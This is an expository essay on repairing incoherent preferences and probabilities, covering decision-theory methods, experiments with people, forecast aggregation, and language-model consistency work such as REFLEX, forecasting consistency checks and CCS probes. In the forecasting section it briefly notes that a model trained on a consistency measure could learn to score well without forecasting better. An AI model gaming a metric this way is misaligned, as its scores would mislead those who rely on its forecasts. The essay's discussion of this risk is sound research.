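When she is never indifferent, this is equivalent to keeping a comparison unless it is part of a cycle of exactly three options. The test gives the following results for the five-option agent.

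| Comparison | Third options that conflict with it | In the core |
|---|---|---|
| E over A | B, C, D | no |
| A over B, A over C, A over D | E | no |
| B over E, C over E, D over E | A | no |
| B over C, B over D, C over D | none | yes |

The core keeps three of the ten comparisons. It ranks B above C above D and leaves A and E uncompared with anything. Discarding every comparison that is on a cycle would be simpler but would leave none, because even B over C is on the longer cycle from A to B to C to E and back to A.

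Nishimura proves that the transitive core is the only rule that meets six conditions. The rule never infers a preference that the person's choices didn't show. It keeps every preference that is on no cycle. Renaming the options makes no difference, and reversing all the choices reverses all the inferences. A preference that survives when the observer looks at many options also survives when he looks at fewer. Finally, a preference survives overall if it survives in every group of three options that contains the two options being compared. This last condition preserves the preference for B over C, since the agent's preferences among B, C and any one other option are always coherent.

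The core works best when the incoherence comes from limited perception. Suppose the coffee drinker couldn't taste a difference of one lump, so she was indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but still preferred three to one. Her indifference isn't transitive, but the core still ranks three lumps above two and two above one, as she presumably would if her sense of taste were more sensitive. It ranks three above two because she prefers three lumps to one but doesn't prefer two to one. In the original example, all three preferences are on one cycle, and the core keeps none of them.

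The test also gives a sensible result for some groups. Suppose a committee ranks one plan at least as high as another whenever at least one member, given her own beliefs about the future, expects it to do at least as well. If members have different beliefs, the committee's preferences can easily form cycles. Under fairly general assumptions, one plan ranks at least as high as another in the core of those preferences only when every member ranks it at least as high.

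The core may give very little guidance to an agent that has to act. The five-option agent could complete its three surviving comparisons in 20 different ways, because A and E can go anywhere in the ranking. A B C D E is the closest to its original preferences, but E B C D A is also allowed and reverses six of them. If the agent chooses among the 20 arbitrarily, most of its ranking is arbitrary. The test also relies on the agent having compared every pair. Nishimura notes that when comparisons are missing, the test can discard preferences that were on no cycle, and no rule meets all six conditions.

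### Testing repair methods against lists of criteria

Each of these methods preserves something different, so some researchers have listed what a good repair should do. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* uses seven criteria to compare a method that returns all the closest rankings with HodgeRank, which fits utilities by least squares. The essay takes the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms as its standard of coherence, but its author, niplav (2023), explains in a summary that this was for convenience, not an endorsement of them as an ideal of rationality.

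| Criterion | Closest rankings | HodgeRank |
|---|---|---|
| Every coherent ranking is a possible result | yes | yes |
| Coherent preferences stay unchanged | yes | yes |
| Polynomial running time | no, NP-hard | yes |
| A single result | no | only if it may contain ties |
| At most polynomially many results | no | only if it may contain ties |
| Every coherent part survives in some result | no | no |
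| Clear divisions between better and worse options survive | yes | conjectured |

The last criterion concerns an agent that prefers every option in one group to every option in another, but may be confused about the order within each group. The closest rankings always keep the preferred group on top. HodgeRank also did so in every case with up to five options, and in random samples with up to 13.

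Under the sixth criterion, a coherent part is a set of options that the agent has fully compared without any cycle, and to which no other option can be added without losing this property. The five-option agent, which prefers E to A, has three such sets: {A, B, C, D}, {B, C, D, E} and {A, E}. No ranking preserves all three. The ranking A B C D E preserves both sets of four, B C D E A preserves {B, C, D, E} and {A, E}, and E A B C D preserves {A, B, C, D} and {A, E}. These three rankings are equally good by this count, although the first reverses one preference and the others reverse three each.

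The essay proves that the sixth criterion is incompatible with the fifth, which requires at most polynomially many results. Suppose an agent has k separate cycles like the coffee drinker's and prefers everything in a higher cycle to everything in a lower one. A coherent part contains two options from each cycle, which can be chosen in three ways, so there are 3ᵏ coherent parts. A ranking can agree with the agent about at most two of the three pairs in each cycle, so it preserves at most 2ᵏ of these parts. Preserving every part in some ranking therefore takes at least (3/2)ᵏ rankings. That is more than 3,300 rankings for 20 cycles, or 60 options, and about 11 million for 40 cycles.

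A method that writes out all these rankings can't run in polynomial time either, though the essay notes that the agent might be able to describe them compactly, one cycle at a time. An agent that needs a single ranking has to give up some coherent part if it has even one cycle. In random samples with seven options, a given coherent part survived in about 93% of the closest rankings, compared with 83% of HodgeRank's results.

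Jabbour and colleagues propose twelve principles for choosing among the repairs of inconsistent beliefs, and find similar conflicts. Uniqueness requires that exactly one repair be selected, while Coverness requires that every original belief appear in at least one selected repair. These conflict because a single selected repair would have to contain every original belief, and so would be as inconsistent as the original. Inconsistent beliefs always have at least two repairs, so Uniqueness also conflicts with Non-Discrimination, which requires an agent with no grounds for comparing repairs to keep them all. None of the selection rules that Jabbour and colleagues assess satisfies Uniqueness.

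Even rules that satisfy the same principles can choose opposite repairs. Suppose a host believes the following four things:

- Ann is at the party.
- Ann is not at the party.
- Bob is not at the party.
- If Ann is at the party, so is Bob.

The host has three possible repairs. He can drop the first belief and keep the other three, or he can drop the second and either one of the last two. The repair that keeps the most beliefs is the first, on which Ann is absent. Another rule compares repairs in pairs, sets aside the beliefs each pair shares, and selects the repairs that conflict with the fewest others. It selects the two repairs on which Ann is present, because these differ only over the last two beliefs, which could both be true. Jabbour and colleagues also describe two ways to measure a repair's distance from the original beliefs. Both satisfy exactly the same principles, but one selects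 the repair without Ann and the other selects the two with her.

Although some of the twelve principles conflict, nine can hold together, so the exercise is still worthwhile. Lists of principles can rule out bad methods, like one whose result depends on how someone phrased a belief. But they can't settle whether a host should keep believing that Ann is at the party, which requires evidence about Ann.

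### Becoming only partly coherent

An agent that can't find the closest coherent credences could still try to become less incoherent. *Updating Incoherent Credences* (De Bona and Staffel 2021) measures incoherence by the smallest total absolute change in credences needed to reach coherence. This total equals the largest loss a bookmaker can guarantee the agent with bets of at most $1 each. Someone with credence 0.5 in rain and 0.6 in no rain is 0.1 away from coherence and can be made to lose $0.10 for certain. If she lowers the 0.6 to 0.55, she halves the guaranteed loss but remains incoherent.

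In earlier work, De Bona and Staffel argued that approaching coherence can also improve accuracy, provided the credences move in the right direction. For the agent with credence 0.4 in A, 0.8 in B and 0.6 in "A and B", the closest repair by squared distance is 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5. Moving halfway there, to 0.45, 0.8 and 0.55, reduces the guaranteed loss from $0.20 to $0.10 and lowers the squared error in all four possible worlds. Lowering only the credence in "A and B", from 0.6 to 0.5, reduces the guaranteed loss by the same amount, but it raises the squared error from 0.56 to 0.65 if A and B are both true.

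The betting measure does not distinguish between these two changes. It also allows infinitely many closest repairs, since any shared value from 0.4 to 0.6 for A and "A and B" is equally close.

De Bona and Staffel apply their measure to learning. Jane and Clara both have credence 0.4 in "A and B", 0.4 in "B without A", 0.9 in B and 0.1 in its negation. The first two credences should add up to the third, so a bookmaker can guarantee that each woman loses $0.10. If they learn that B is true, Jane plans to have credence 0.5 in A, and Clara plans to have 0.3. Both would then have coherent credences. But Clara's plan raises her guaranteed loss from $0.10 to $0.23, while Jane's adds nothing to hers because it fits one of the closest repairs of her present credences. Any planned credence in A between 4/9 and 5/9 would avoid the increase. De Bona and Staffel call such plans tolerant conditionalization,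 after conditionalization, the standard rule for coherent agents.

They don't regard minimal change as a strict requirement. It suits agents who don't know where their incoherence comes from and so have reason to change as little as possible. An agent that discovers the mistake should correct it, even if that changes its credences more than a minimal repair would. For example, a forecaster who finds that she misread a pressure chart should revise the credences she based on it and leave the others alone.

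Boris Babic's *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2020) objects to the norm that agents should aim to be approximately coherent. As De Bona and Staffel describe it, he considers incoherent agents who update by a version of the standard rule without first making their credences coherent, and he objects that the evidence they happen to receive can enlarge a small incoherence or remove it. Suppose a doctor has credence 0.1 that a test will be positive, 0.06 that it will be positive and the patient ill, and 0.08 that it will be positive and the patient healthy. The last two add up to 0.14 instead of 0.1. Her credences about a negative result are coherent, so she is only 0.04 away from coherence.

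If the test is negative, the doctor divides her credences about that result by 0.9 and becomes coherent. If it is positive, she divides by 0.1 and ends up with credence 0.6 that the patient is ill and 0.8 that the patient is healthy, which is 0.4 away from coherence. A colleague who made a larger mistake, but only in her credences about a negative result, would become coherent after the same positive test. It seems odd to call the doctor more rational than her colleague before the test if the result can reverse the comparison.

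De Bona and Staffel draw the opposite lesson, that an incoherent agent should update differently. If the doctor follows tolerant conditionalization, she will be coherent whatever the test shows, but the rule gives her little guidance. Her closest repairs lower the 0.06, the 0.08 or both by a total of 0.04, so after a positive test the rule allows her any credence in illness from 0.2 to 0.6. A small incoherence can leave a very wide choice of repairs when the agent thought the evidence improbable.

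David Thorstad raises a different doubt in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*. He argues that agents with limited abilities must often choose between ways of thinking that promote coherence and ways that promote accuracy or good decisions.

| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
| Safety rating (stars) | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |

A buyer who compares cars by price, and by safety only when prices are equal, has the coherent ranking C, B, A. But she would refuse to pay even $1 more for a much safer car. A common improvement is to ignore price differences of less than $1,000 and then compare safety. The buyer now prefers A to B and B to C, because the prices are close and the first car in each pair is safer. She also prefers C to A, because C is $1,200 cheaper. The new rule is better than the old one, but it makes her preferences cyclic.

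Judgements of fact can involve the same tradeoff between accuracy and coherence. To decide which of two cities is larger, people can check a list of clues, such as whether a city has an airport, and stop at the first clue that favours one of them. Waiting until one city is two clues ahead should prevent a single misleading clue from deciding the answer, but people can then judge that the first city is larger than the second, the second larger than the third, and the third larger than the first. Thorstad adds that people do better with several such methods, each suited to different situations, and that every method adds another chance of conflicting answers. He claims only that the tradeoff is common, and some methods may improve both accuracy and coherence.

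Thorstad's argument is compatible with the theorem that incoherent credences always have a coherent alternative that is more accurate in every world, because that alternative may be too hard to find. He compares methods that agents can use, and among these the more coherent method may be less accurate.

The car buyer could become coherent by going back to price alone, but that would reverse two of her three preferences, and she would again turn down a car with 1.5 more stars to save $400. The ranking A B C reverses only her preference for C over A, where her rule ignored a difference of three stars. But two other rankings also reverse only one preference. To see that A B C suits her better than those, she would have to weigh price against safety for all three cars, which her simple rule was meant to help her avoid.

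## Evidence from people: how inconsistent choices and forecasts are repaired

### Finding the ranking closest to a person's choices

Economists usually infer incoherent preferences from a person's choices. When no ranking fits all of those choices, they still want to know which outcomes would be better for her. In *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, Apesteguia and Ballester propose using the ranking closest to her choices.

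For each choice a person makes, the swaps index counts the available options that a given ranking places above the one she chose. The average count per choice measures how badly that ranking fits her choices, and the index is the lowest average that any ranking achieves. If she chooses exactly once between each pair of options, a ranking's total count is the number of her comparisons that it reverses. The index therefore extends the closest repair, the ranking that reverses the fewest comparisons, to larger menus and repeated choices.

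The following case adapts one of their examples to ten lunches in a canteen.

| Available | Chosen | Times |
|---|---|---|
| Soup, pasta | Soup | 4 |
| Pasta, salad | Pasta | 4 |
| Soup, salad | Salad | 1 |
| Soup, pasta, salad | Pasta | 1 |

No ranking fits all ten choices, but the ranking soup, pasta, salad fits the first eight. On each of the other two days, the customer passed over one higher-ranked option, soup, so the total is 2 and the index is 0.2. The next best ranking is pasta, salad, soup, with a total of 4, and the worst is salad, pasta, soup, with 9.

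Other methods give different results for the same lunches. Bernheim and Rangel rank one option above another if the person never chose the second when the first was available. This puts salad above soup, because the customer never took soup when there was salad. The transitive core, which keeps only comparisons that pass a test against every third option, puts pasta above soup. The swaps index contradicts both rankings because it gives more weight to choices the customer made more often.

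Counting the better options a person passed over also distinguishes serious lapses from slight ones. An older measure by Houtman and Maks counts only how many choices must be ignored to make the rest coherent, so taking the worst of five dishes counts the same as taking the second best. The swaps index counts taking the worst dish as four and taking the second best as one.

The closest ranking also depends on how much coherence is required. In another of Apesteguia and Ballester's examples, a person chooses among four gambles, P, Q, R and S, and the independence axiom requires her to prefer P to Q if and only if she prefers R to S. She picks P over Q four times, Q from a menu of P, Q and S three times, and S over R three times. If independence isn't required, the closest ranking puts P above Q and has an index of 0.3. If it is required, the closest ranking puts Q above P and has an index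 of 0.4, because putting P above Q would also mean putting R above S, which conflicts with her choices of S over R.

### When the closest ranking is the true one

Apesteguia and Ballester argue that the closest ranking can be a person's true ranking, even if she sometimes chooses against it. Suppose that for any two options, she chooses the better one more often than the worse one across all menus that contain both. They prove that her true ranking then has the lowest count, and that no other ranking ties with it if her choices cover every menu.

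The proof starts with any other ranking, which must have two neighbouring options in the wrong order. Exchanging them changes the count only where she chose one of the two from a menu that contained both. Since she chose the better one at least as often as the worse one, the exchange can't raise the count, and repeating such exchanges leads to the true ranking.

Several common models of error meet the condition, including those in which an option's appeal to a person fluctuates randomly or her hand occasionally slips. The condition can fail if she overlooks options, because she will rarely choose a favourite that she rarely notices.

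The condition also makes the true ranking easy to find. For each pair, an observer can count how often she chose each option when both were available. These counts contain no cycle, so sorting the options by them gives the true ranking. But Apesteguia and Ballester show that finding the closest ranking in general is equivalent to the linear ordering problem, a weighted version of the NP-hard search for the ranking with the fewest reversals. They recommend using the existing exact algorithms and faster approximations for that problem.

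The search becomes hard only when the counts run in a circle. With few observations, that could happen by chance. If it persists as observations accumulate, the person doesn't meet the condition, and the theorem gives no reason to think that the closest ranking is her true one. This is true of the coffee drinker, whose choices always run in the same circle.

Apesteguia and Ballester applied the index to an experiment by Harbaugh, Krause and Berry (2001) to measure how incoherent real choices are. The participants were 31 seven-year-olds, 42 eleven-year-olds and 55 people aged 21. Each chose from 11 menus offering different quantities of two goods. For 70 of the 128 participants, every choice fitted a single ranking. The share for whom this wasn't true was 74% among the seven-year-olds, 38% among the eleven-year-olds and 35% among the 21-year-olds.

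Most of the incoherence was slight. Of the 58 participants whose choices fitted no ranking, 34 had passed over only one better option across all 11 choices. The worst case, a 21-year-old, had passed over 15. Measuring severity by the number of better options passed over can change who counts as more consistent. Making the remaining choices coherent would require ignoring two of participant 119's choices and three of participant 60's. But participant 119 had passed over five better options and participant 60 only three.

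These results suggest that many people are nearly coherent, enough that the closest repair is easy. But eleven choices are a weak test because they leave most pairs of options uncompared. A longer series could reveal more cycles.

### Letting people repair their own choices

People who see that their choices are inconsistent can draw on more than those choices when deciding what to change. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) gave 110 people, most of them undergraduates at Ohio State University, the chance to see and revise their inconsistencies. Participants chose between lotteries with prizes of up to $30, and any decision could determine their payment.

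Participants first considered six rules, including transitivity and independence. For each one, they decided whether to have the rule determine a choice for them or to make that choice themselves. Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of each rule, to detect people who would accept anything. The opposite of transitivity, for example, requires someone who has picked A over B and B over C to pick C over A. Of the participants, 83% chose to use transitivity and 11% chose to use its opposite.

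The participants then made 33 lottery choices, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had selected because people in earlier studies often broke the rules on them. Of those who had adopted transitivity, 43% violated it at least once. Across the six rules, people who had adopted a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't. That difference could easily be due to chance, but adopting a rule evidently didn't make people more likely to follow it.

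Finally, participants saw each rule they had broken next to the choices that broke it, with an explanation of which choices would have followed the rule. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

| Rule | Violations | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| Choose the same way each time | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% | 8% |
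| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 3% |
| Take the lottery with better odds at every prize level | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% | 1% |
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Opposite rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |

"Other" covers people who dropped the rule and changed their choices as well, and people whose new choices still broke it.

In Nielsen and Rehbeck's study, participants removed most of their violations of transitivity, nearly always by changing their choices and keeping the rule. They were much less willing or able to do this for independence. Nielsen and Rehbeck can't tell whether participants disagreed with what independence implied or found it harder to understand.

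Fatigue may explain some of the conflicts that remained, since repair takes effort even when someone else has already found the inconsistency. Participants left 31% of conflicts in place at the first opportunity to revise a rule and 40% at the last, though this difference could be due to chance. In a version where people had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, the figures were 33% and 65%, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

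The experiment can't show whether participants became fully coherent, because they dealt with each violation separately and Nielsen and Rehbeck didn't check the new choices for fresh conflicts. The researchers also didn't design the experiment to study how the revised choices differed from the original ones. In a cycle of three lotteries, reversing any one choice restores coherence, so a high rate of revision doesn't show how people decide which choice to give up.

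An online version with 500 participants raises a doubt about what the revisions mean, because some participants may have been following whatever rule was on the screen. It tested only independence and its opposite. People who had broken independence changed their choices to fit it 31% of the time and dropped the rule 24% of the time. The figures were almost the same for its opposite, 31% and 22%, though hardly anyone would defend that rule on reflection.

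The online participants also took a test of cognitive reflection, a set of puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Participants with below-average scores changed their choices to fit the independence axiom 36% of the time and dropped the axiom 17% of the time. Those with above-average scores changed their choices 27% of the time and dropped the axiom 30% of the time. If the revisions came from careful thought about the axiom, we would expect the better scorers to favor it more often, unless careful thought leads people to reject it.

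### Revisions that move in one direction

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, showed them which choices conflicted with the axioms of expected utility, and let them reconsider. Some of the conflicts arose because a student had answered the same question differently when it was framed differently. The reconsidered choices were more consistent with all but one of the axioms.

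The students' revised choices may also have shown less risk aversion, meaning less willingness to give up expected returns for safety. Benjamin's 2022 summary of the study, which gives the sample as 601 students, reports this decrease, but a University of Michigan seminar announcement says only that the revised choices "may" show less risk aversion.

This shift towards risk matters for fidelity. If the inconsistencies were random slips in both directions, removing them would probably leave the average attitude to risk about the same. A consistent shift means either that the original choices were biased towards caution or that revising them pushed the students towards risk. Benjamin and colleagues take the first view. Their key assumption is that reasoned choices reflect a person's preferences better than untutored ones, and because the experiment's interpretation depends on that assumption,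 the experiment can't confirm it.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking the students about their choices again months later, without mentioning the axioms. If the revised attitudes to risk lasted and the students still endorsed them, that would be some evidence that the revision had corrected a mistake. If the students went back to their original caution, the revised choices would look more like a temporary effect of the procedure.

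### Is there a coherent preference to recover?

In Caltech's *Mistakes and Rethinking Behavioral Economics*, Nielsen acknowledges that calling a choice a mistake is odd. Economists normally infer that a shopper who picks apples over oranges prefers apples, and it sounds crazy to tell her that she likes oranges more. To address this, Nielsen studies the principles people like as well as the choices they make.

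In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object to the very idea of correcting choices to reveal a coherent preference underneath. They argue that doing so means picturing a person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell that distorts its decisions, and that psychology gives no reason to believe in such an agent.

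Suppose a customer chooses cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. He may know all about both and make no error in reasoning. There may be no fact about which he really prefers, in which case no method can recover one.

The 2013 version of *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* makes claims that are open to this objection. People often value a thing more once they own it. The paper describes the preference that ignores ownership as the rational one, and the swaps index identifies that preference. Under certain conditions, the index also identifies the long-run preferences of people who are especially impatient about the present. But someone attached to her own mug may not be making a mistake, and a repair that removes the attachment would then lose something she cared about.

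Apesteguia and Ballester can reply that their theorem only describes what the closest ranking would be if a true ranking existed, and that the index still measures distance if none does. They treat a low index as a reason to trust the closest ranking and a high one as a reason for caution. This partly answers the objection, but even a low index can't show that the few choices that don't fit the ranking were errors. For example, the customer who usually finds fruit at the front will seem to prefer fruit, with only occasional lapses.

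Nielsen and Rehbeck's results suggest another reply. Their participants adopted transitivity before seeing any conflict and usually kept it afterwards, so the standard of coherence was their own. One can therefore defend the aim of becoming coherent without assuming an inner agent, although the results don't show that the participants had coherent preferences all along.

One participant in the online study said that the choices that broke the rule had been the hardest to make, and that they had changed all of them to follow the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that some people may use the axioms to help with difficult choices. If so, revising the choice creates a preference where there was none, and several revisions might have matched the person's earlier feelings equally well.

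### Combining and repairing forecasts

Researchers can test repaired forecasts against what happened, without assuming anything about what a forecaster really believed. Most of this work combines the forecasts of many people, because a pool of forecasts can be incoherent in ways that simple averaging doesn't remove.

If all forecasters are coherent and cover the same events, their average forecasts are coherent too. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, point out that neither condition usually holds. In their example, a forecaster called Chris gives one event a probability of 0 but gives 0.6 to that event and another both happening, which makes the group's averages incoherent. Averages can also be incoherent when forecasters skip questions. If one forecaster gives 0.3 to a candidate winning Ohio and another gives 0.5 to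 her winning both Ohio and Florida, the two forecasts are incoherent together, even though each forecaster may be coherent.

The remedy is the coherent approximation principle, which replaces everyone's estimates with the coherent forecasts that have the smallest total squared distance from them. When all the judges are coherent and answer the same questions, the result is the ordinary average. Otherwise it requires the same kind of projection as repairing one person's credences, which quickly becomes impractical as the number of questions grows. For example, the winners of fifty states can combine in 2⁵⁰ ways, or about a million billion.

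Predd and colleagues use successive orthogonal projection, which replaces the full projection with many small ones. The method takes a few related events, replaces their forecasts with the nearest coherent ones, moves to another small group, and repeats until the forecasts settle. Suppose the pooled forecast is 0.5 that a candidate wins Ohio, 0.6 that she wins Ohio and Florida, and 0.7 that she wins Ohio, Florida and Virginia. These forecasts are incoherent because each probability should be at most the one before it.

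| Step | Ohio | Ohio and Florida | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Repair the first two | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.7 |
| Repair the last two | 0.55 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Repair the first two | 0.5875 | 0.5875 | 0.625 |
| Limit | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

In this case the limit is also the closest repair. Every step that changes the forecasts reduces their squared error whatever the result of the election, for the same geometric reason that a full projection does. Stopping early therefore still makes the forecasts more accurate. In tests on several real data sets, Predd and colleagues found the method orders of magnitude faster than existing tools.

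The saving comes with a risk of missing incoherence, because small groups of forecasts can each be coherent when the whole set is not. Suppose the same two candidates compete in three states. A forecaster gives each candidate a probability of 0.5 in every state, and is certain that any two states will have different winners. Her forecasts for any two states are coherent, including the forecast that their winners will differ. But her forecasts for all three are not, because with only two candidates, at least two states must have the same winner. A method that checked two states at a time would leave these forecasts unchanged.

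*Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2011) applied this approach to nearly half a million probability estimates from about 16,000 judges on the 2008 US presidential election. The method gives more weight to judges who seem more credible. Wang, Kulkarni and Poor (2009) had proposed the coherence of a judge's own forecasts as one sign of credibility that is available before the election.

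In Pettigrew's example of two flu experts, Benito's credences in a pandemic and its negation add up to 0.8 and Amira's add up to 0.6, so Benito is closer to coherence. He also thinks a pandemic is less likely than she does, so giving his forecasts twice the weight of hers lowers their combined credence in a pandemic from 0.5 to about 0.43.

On the election data, the weighted forecasts were significantly more accurate than those from unweighted coherent adjustment, and took a similar time to compute. Both methods repair the forecasts, so the improvement comes from the weights. This suggests that incoherence can be a useful sign that a judge's other opinions are unreliable. Making a careless judge's forecasts coherent may still leave them poor, and the weighted method also reduces their influence.

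Wang, Kulkarni and Poor tried two further changes on the same data. The first holds some forecasts fixed while adjusting the others, and the second corrects for psychological biases in people's probability estimates. Both made the combined forecasts more accurate than coherent adjustment alone. The coherent forecasts closest to the judges' original ones were therefore not the most accurate, and improving on them required information beyond the inconsistencies.

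## Experiments with language models made more consistent

A language model usually answers each question separately, so its answers can contradict one another. Researchers have tried to remove these contradictions by correcting the answers afterwards, searching for a consistent set of answers, and training models to answer consistently. In each experiment, the model's original answers may stay the same, improve, or be replaced by different ones.

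### Repairing answers with a solver

When asked whether a giraffe or a spider gives live birth, a model may accept both answers and be more confident about the spider. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues use this example in *Language Models with Rationality* (2023) to introduce REFLEX, a system that finds and repairs such conflicts. They count a model as believing a statement if it answers "yes" when asked whether the statement is true. Earlier systems also used solvers to reconcile a model's answers, but REFLEX gets the logical links from the model, whereas one of the earlier systems, BeliefBank (2021), needed people to supply them by hand.

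REFLEX first turns each possible answer into a statement, such as "giraffes give live birth", and prompts the model for reasons the statement might be true. The model might output that mammals give live birth and that a giraffe is a mammal. REFLEX then prompts the model to judge whether each reason is true and whether together they imply the answer, and records the model's confidence each time. It does the same for the reasons behind those reasons and for the negation of every statement. The resulting network averages more than 350 nodes per question.

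A solver then chooses which statements to treat as true by finding the lowest total penalty. Changing a belief or breaking a rule adds a penalty equal to the model's confidence in it. Suppose the model has confidence 0.8 that giraffes give live birth and 0.9 that spiders do. It has confidence 0.95 in each of the two facts about mammals and 0.9 in the rule that links them to the giraffe. Accepting both answers adds a penalty of 1, and rejecting the giraffe adds 1.7, which is 0.8 for the belief and 0.9 for the broken rule. The solver therefore rejects the spider, for a penalty of 0.9, even though the model was more confident in that answer.

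This is a closest repair in which confidence determines how much each change counts. Finding it requires solving a weighted maximum satisfiability problem. Such problems are NP-hard, but an existing solver found exact solutions for these networks. REFLEX then discards any rules that still conflict with the chosen beliefs.

Kassner and colleagues tested REFLEX on three sets of multiple-choice questions, using a model with 11 billion parameters. To measure consistency, they took the rules whose premises the model believed and calculated the share whose conclusions it also believed.

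| Test set | Questions | Consistency before | Consistency after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 339 | 87.0% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| OBQA | 500 | 88.2% | 95.9% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 784 | 85.7% | 96.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

Consistency rose by 8 to 11 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed. There were about two more correct answers on the first set, five more on the second and two fewer on the third. Much of the gain in consistency came from the simple links between statements and their negations. When Kassner and colleagues hid those links from the solver, consistency on a separate set of EntailmentBank questions fell from 96.1% to 90.4%.

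The solver can replace a correct answer with a wrong one if the model's other beliefs are wrong. One question asked which type of water reservoir could always provide fresh water. The model at first correctly rejected river deltas. But it also strongly believed that river deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs could always provide fresh water, so the solver changed the correct answer. Kassner and colleagues examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong and found incorrect beliefs like these in about 30% of them. In about another 30%, the network lacked a rule it needed. For example, REFLEX concluded that a human can't survive the loss of a lung because the network had no rule that a person with two lungs can live with one.

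REFLEX therefore preserves the beliefs the model is most confident in, even if they are false. It also repairs beliefs only in a network built for one question and leaves the model unchanged, so the same contradictions can return with the next question. Kassner and colleagues suggested feeding the corrections back into the model, and by 2025 other researchers were training models directly on their own consistent answers.

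### Repairing a model's forecasts

Probabilities allow a similar repair. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested models of that year, including GPT-4o and o1-mini, on ten kinds of logical check. One requires the forecasts for an event and its negation to add up to 1. Another requires the probability of P times the probability of Q given P to equal the probability of both.

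The measure of inconsistency was the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. This resembles a Dutch book, except that the prices move as the trader bets. Forecasts of 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its negation guarantee a profit of about $0.01 in a market of the size used, and forecasts at least this inconsistent counted as failures. o1-mini failed the negation check on 58% of questions taken from forecasting websites.

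More consistent models were usually more accurate. The correlation between inconsistency on the conditional check and forecasting error was 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. Other checks were less informative, and on the news questions, models that did worse on the negation check tended to forecast slightly better. Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested a limited selection of forecasters, and that part of the correlation exists because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

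They then tested whether making a model more consistent would improve its forecasts. Their ArbitrageForecaster takes a question, generates logically related ones, gets the model's forecast for each, adjusts the forecasts to make them consistent, and reports the new forecast for the original question. If the model gives 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation, the new forecast for the event is about 0.45, which is also the closest repair by binary Kullback–Leibler divergence. The procedure can be applied again to its own output.

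This made GPT-4o mini's forecasts more consistent on the checks it targeted, especially negation. But Paleka and colleagues found no reliable improvement in accuracy or on the other checks.

The guaranteed gain in accuracy from a closest repair can be tiny. Changing forecasts of 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its negation to 0.45 and 0.55 reduces the total squared error by only 0.005. ArbitrageForecaster reports only the forecast for the event, and if the event happens, its squared error rises from 0.25 to about 0.30.

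A model can also pass many of the checks without forecasting anything. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes both the negation check and the check that rewording a question doesn't change the answer. Answering this way is close to an arbitrary repair. The forecaster would fail the conditional check, because it would give 0.5 to both events happening when its other answers imply 0.5 times 0.5, or 0.25. Paleka and colleagues expect that passing many different checks is hard without a consistent picture of the world. They warn that a model trained on their measure could learn to score well without forecasting better.

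### A consistent reading of the wrong feature

Some researchers hoped to use consistency to discover what a model knows, even when its answers are wrong. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which assumes that truth has consistency properties that few other features in a language model share.

As a model processes text, it produces lists of numbers called activations. CCS gives the model two versions of each question, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A simple formula called a probe turns the activations for each version into a probability. If the probabilities are p for "yes" and q for "no", training adjusts the probe to minimise the sum over all questions of

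(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second discourages the probe from always giving 0.5 and 0.5, which would make the first term zero but give no information.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can get a perfect score by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. Suppose a probe gives p = 1 and q = 0 for questions with an even number of letters, and p = 0 and q = 1 for the rest. Both terms of the score are zero for every question, though the probe has nothing to do with truth. They also proved, for a slightly corrected version of the score, that any probe can be converted into one that gives any chosen set of yes-or-no answers and has the same score.

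These theorems show that misleading probes exist, but not that training finds them. To test that, Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing film reviews. They used 50 probes, differing only in their random starting values, that were meant to detect whether a review was positive or negative. With the extra words, the probes did this no better than chance, and many instead detected perfectly which word had been added.

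In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice on whether the review was positive, and the probes learned to predict her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a third experiment, the prompt only described Alice's views in general terms. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes still learned to predict her opinion, though the CCS probes did fairly well on other texts.

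The effect was weaker in a model trained to follow instructions, and the prompt had to repeat Alice's opinion several times to produce a similarly clear result. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS made similar predictions to a standard statistical method that finds the largest differences in the data without using consistency. They conclude that such methods find whichever feature is most prominent. CCS doesn't change the model, so none of the model's answers are lost, but researchers could mistake a consistent reading of its activations for the model's knowledge.

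### Labels that predict one another

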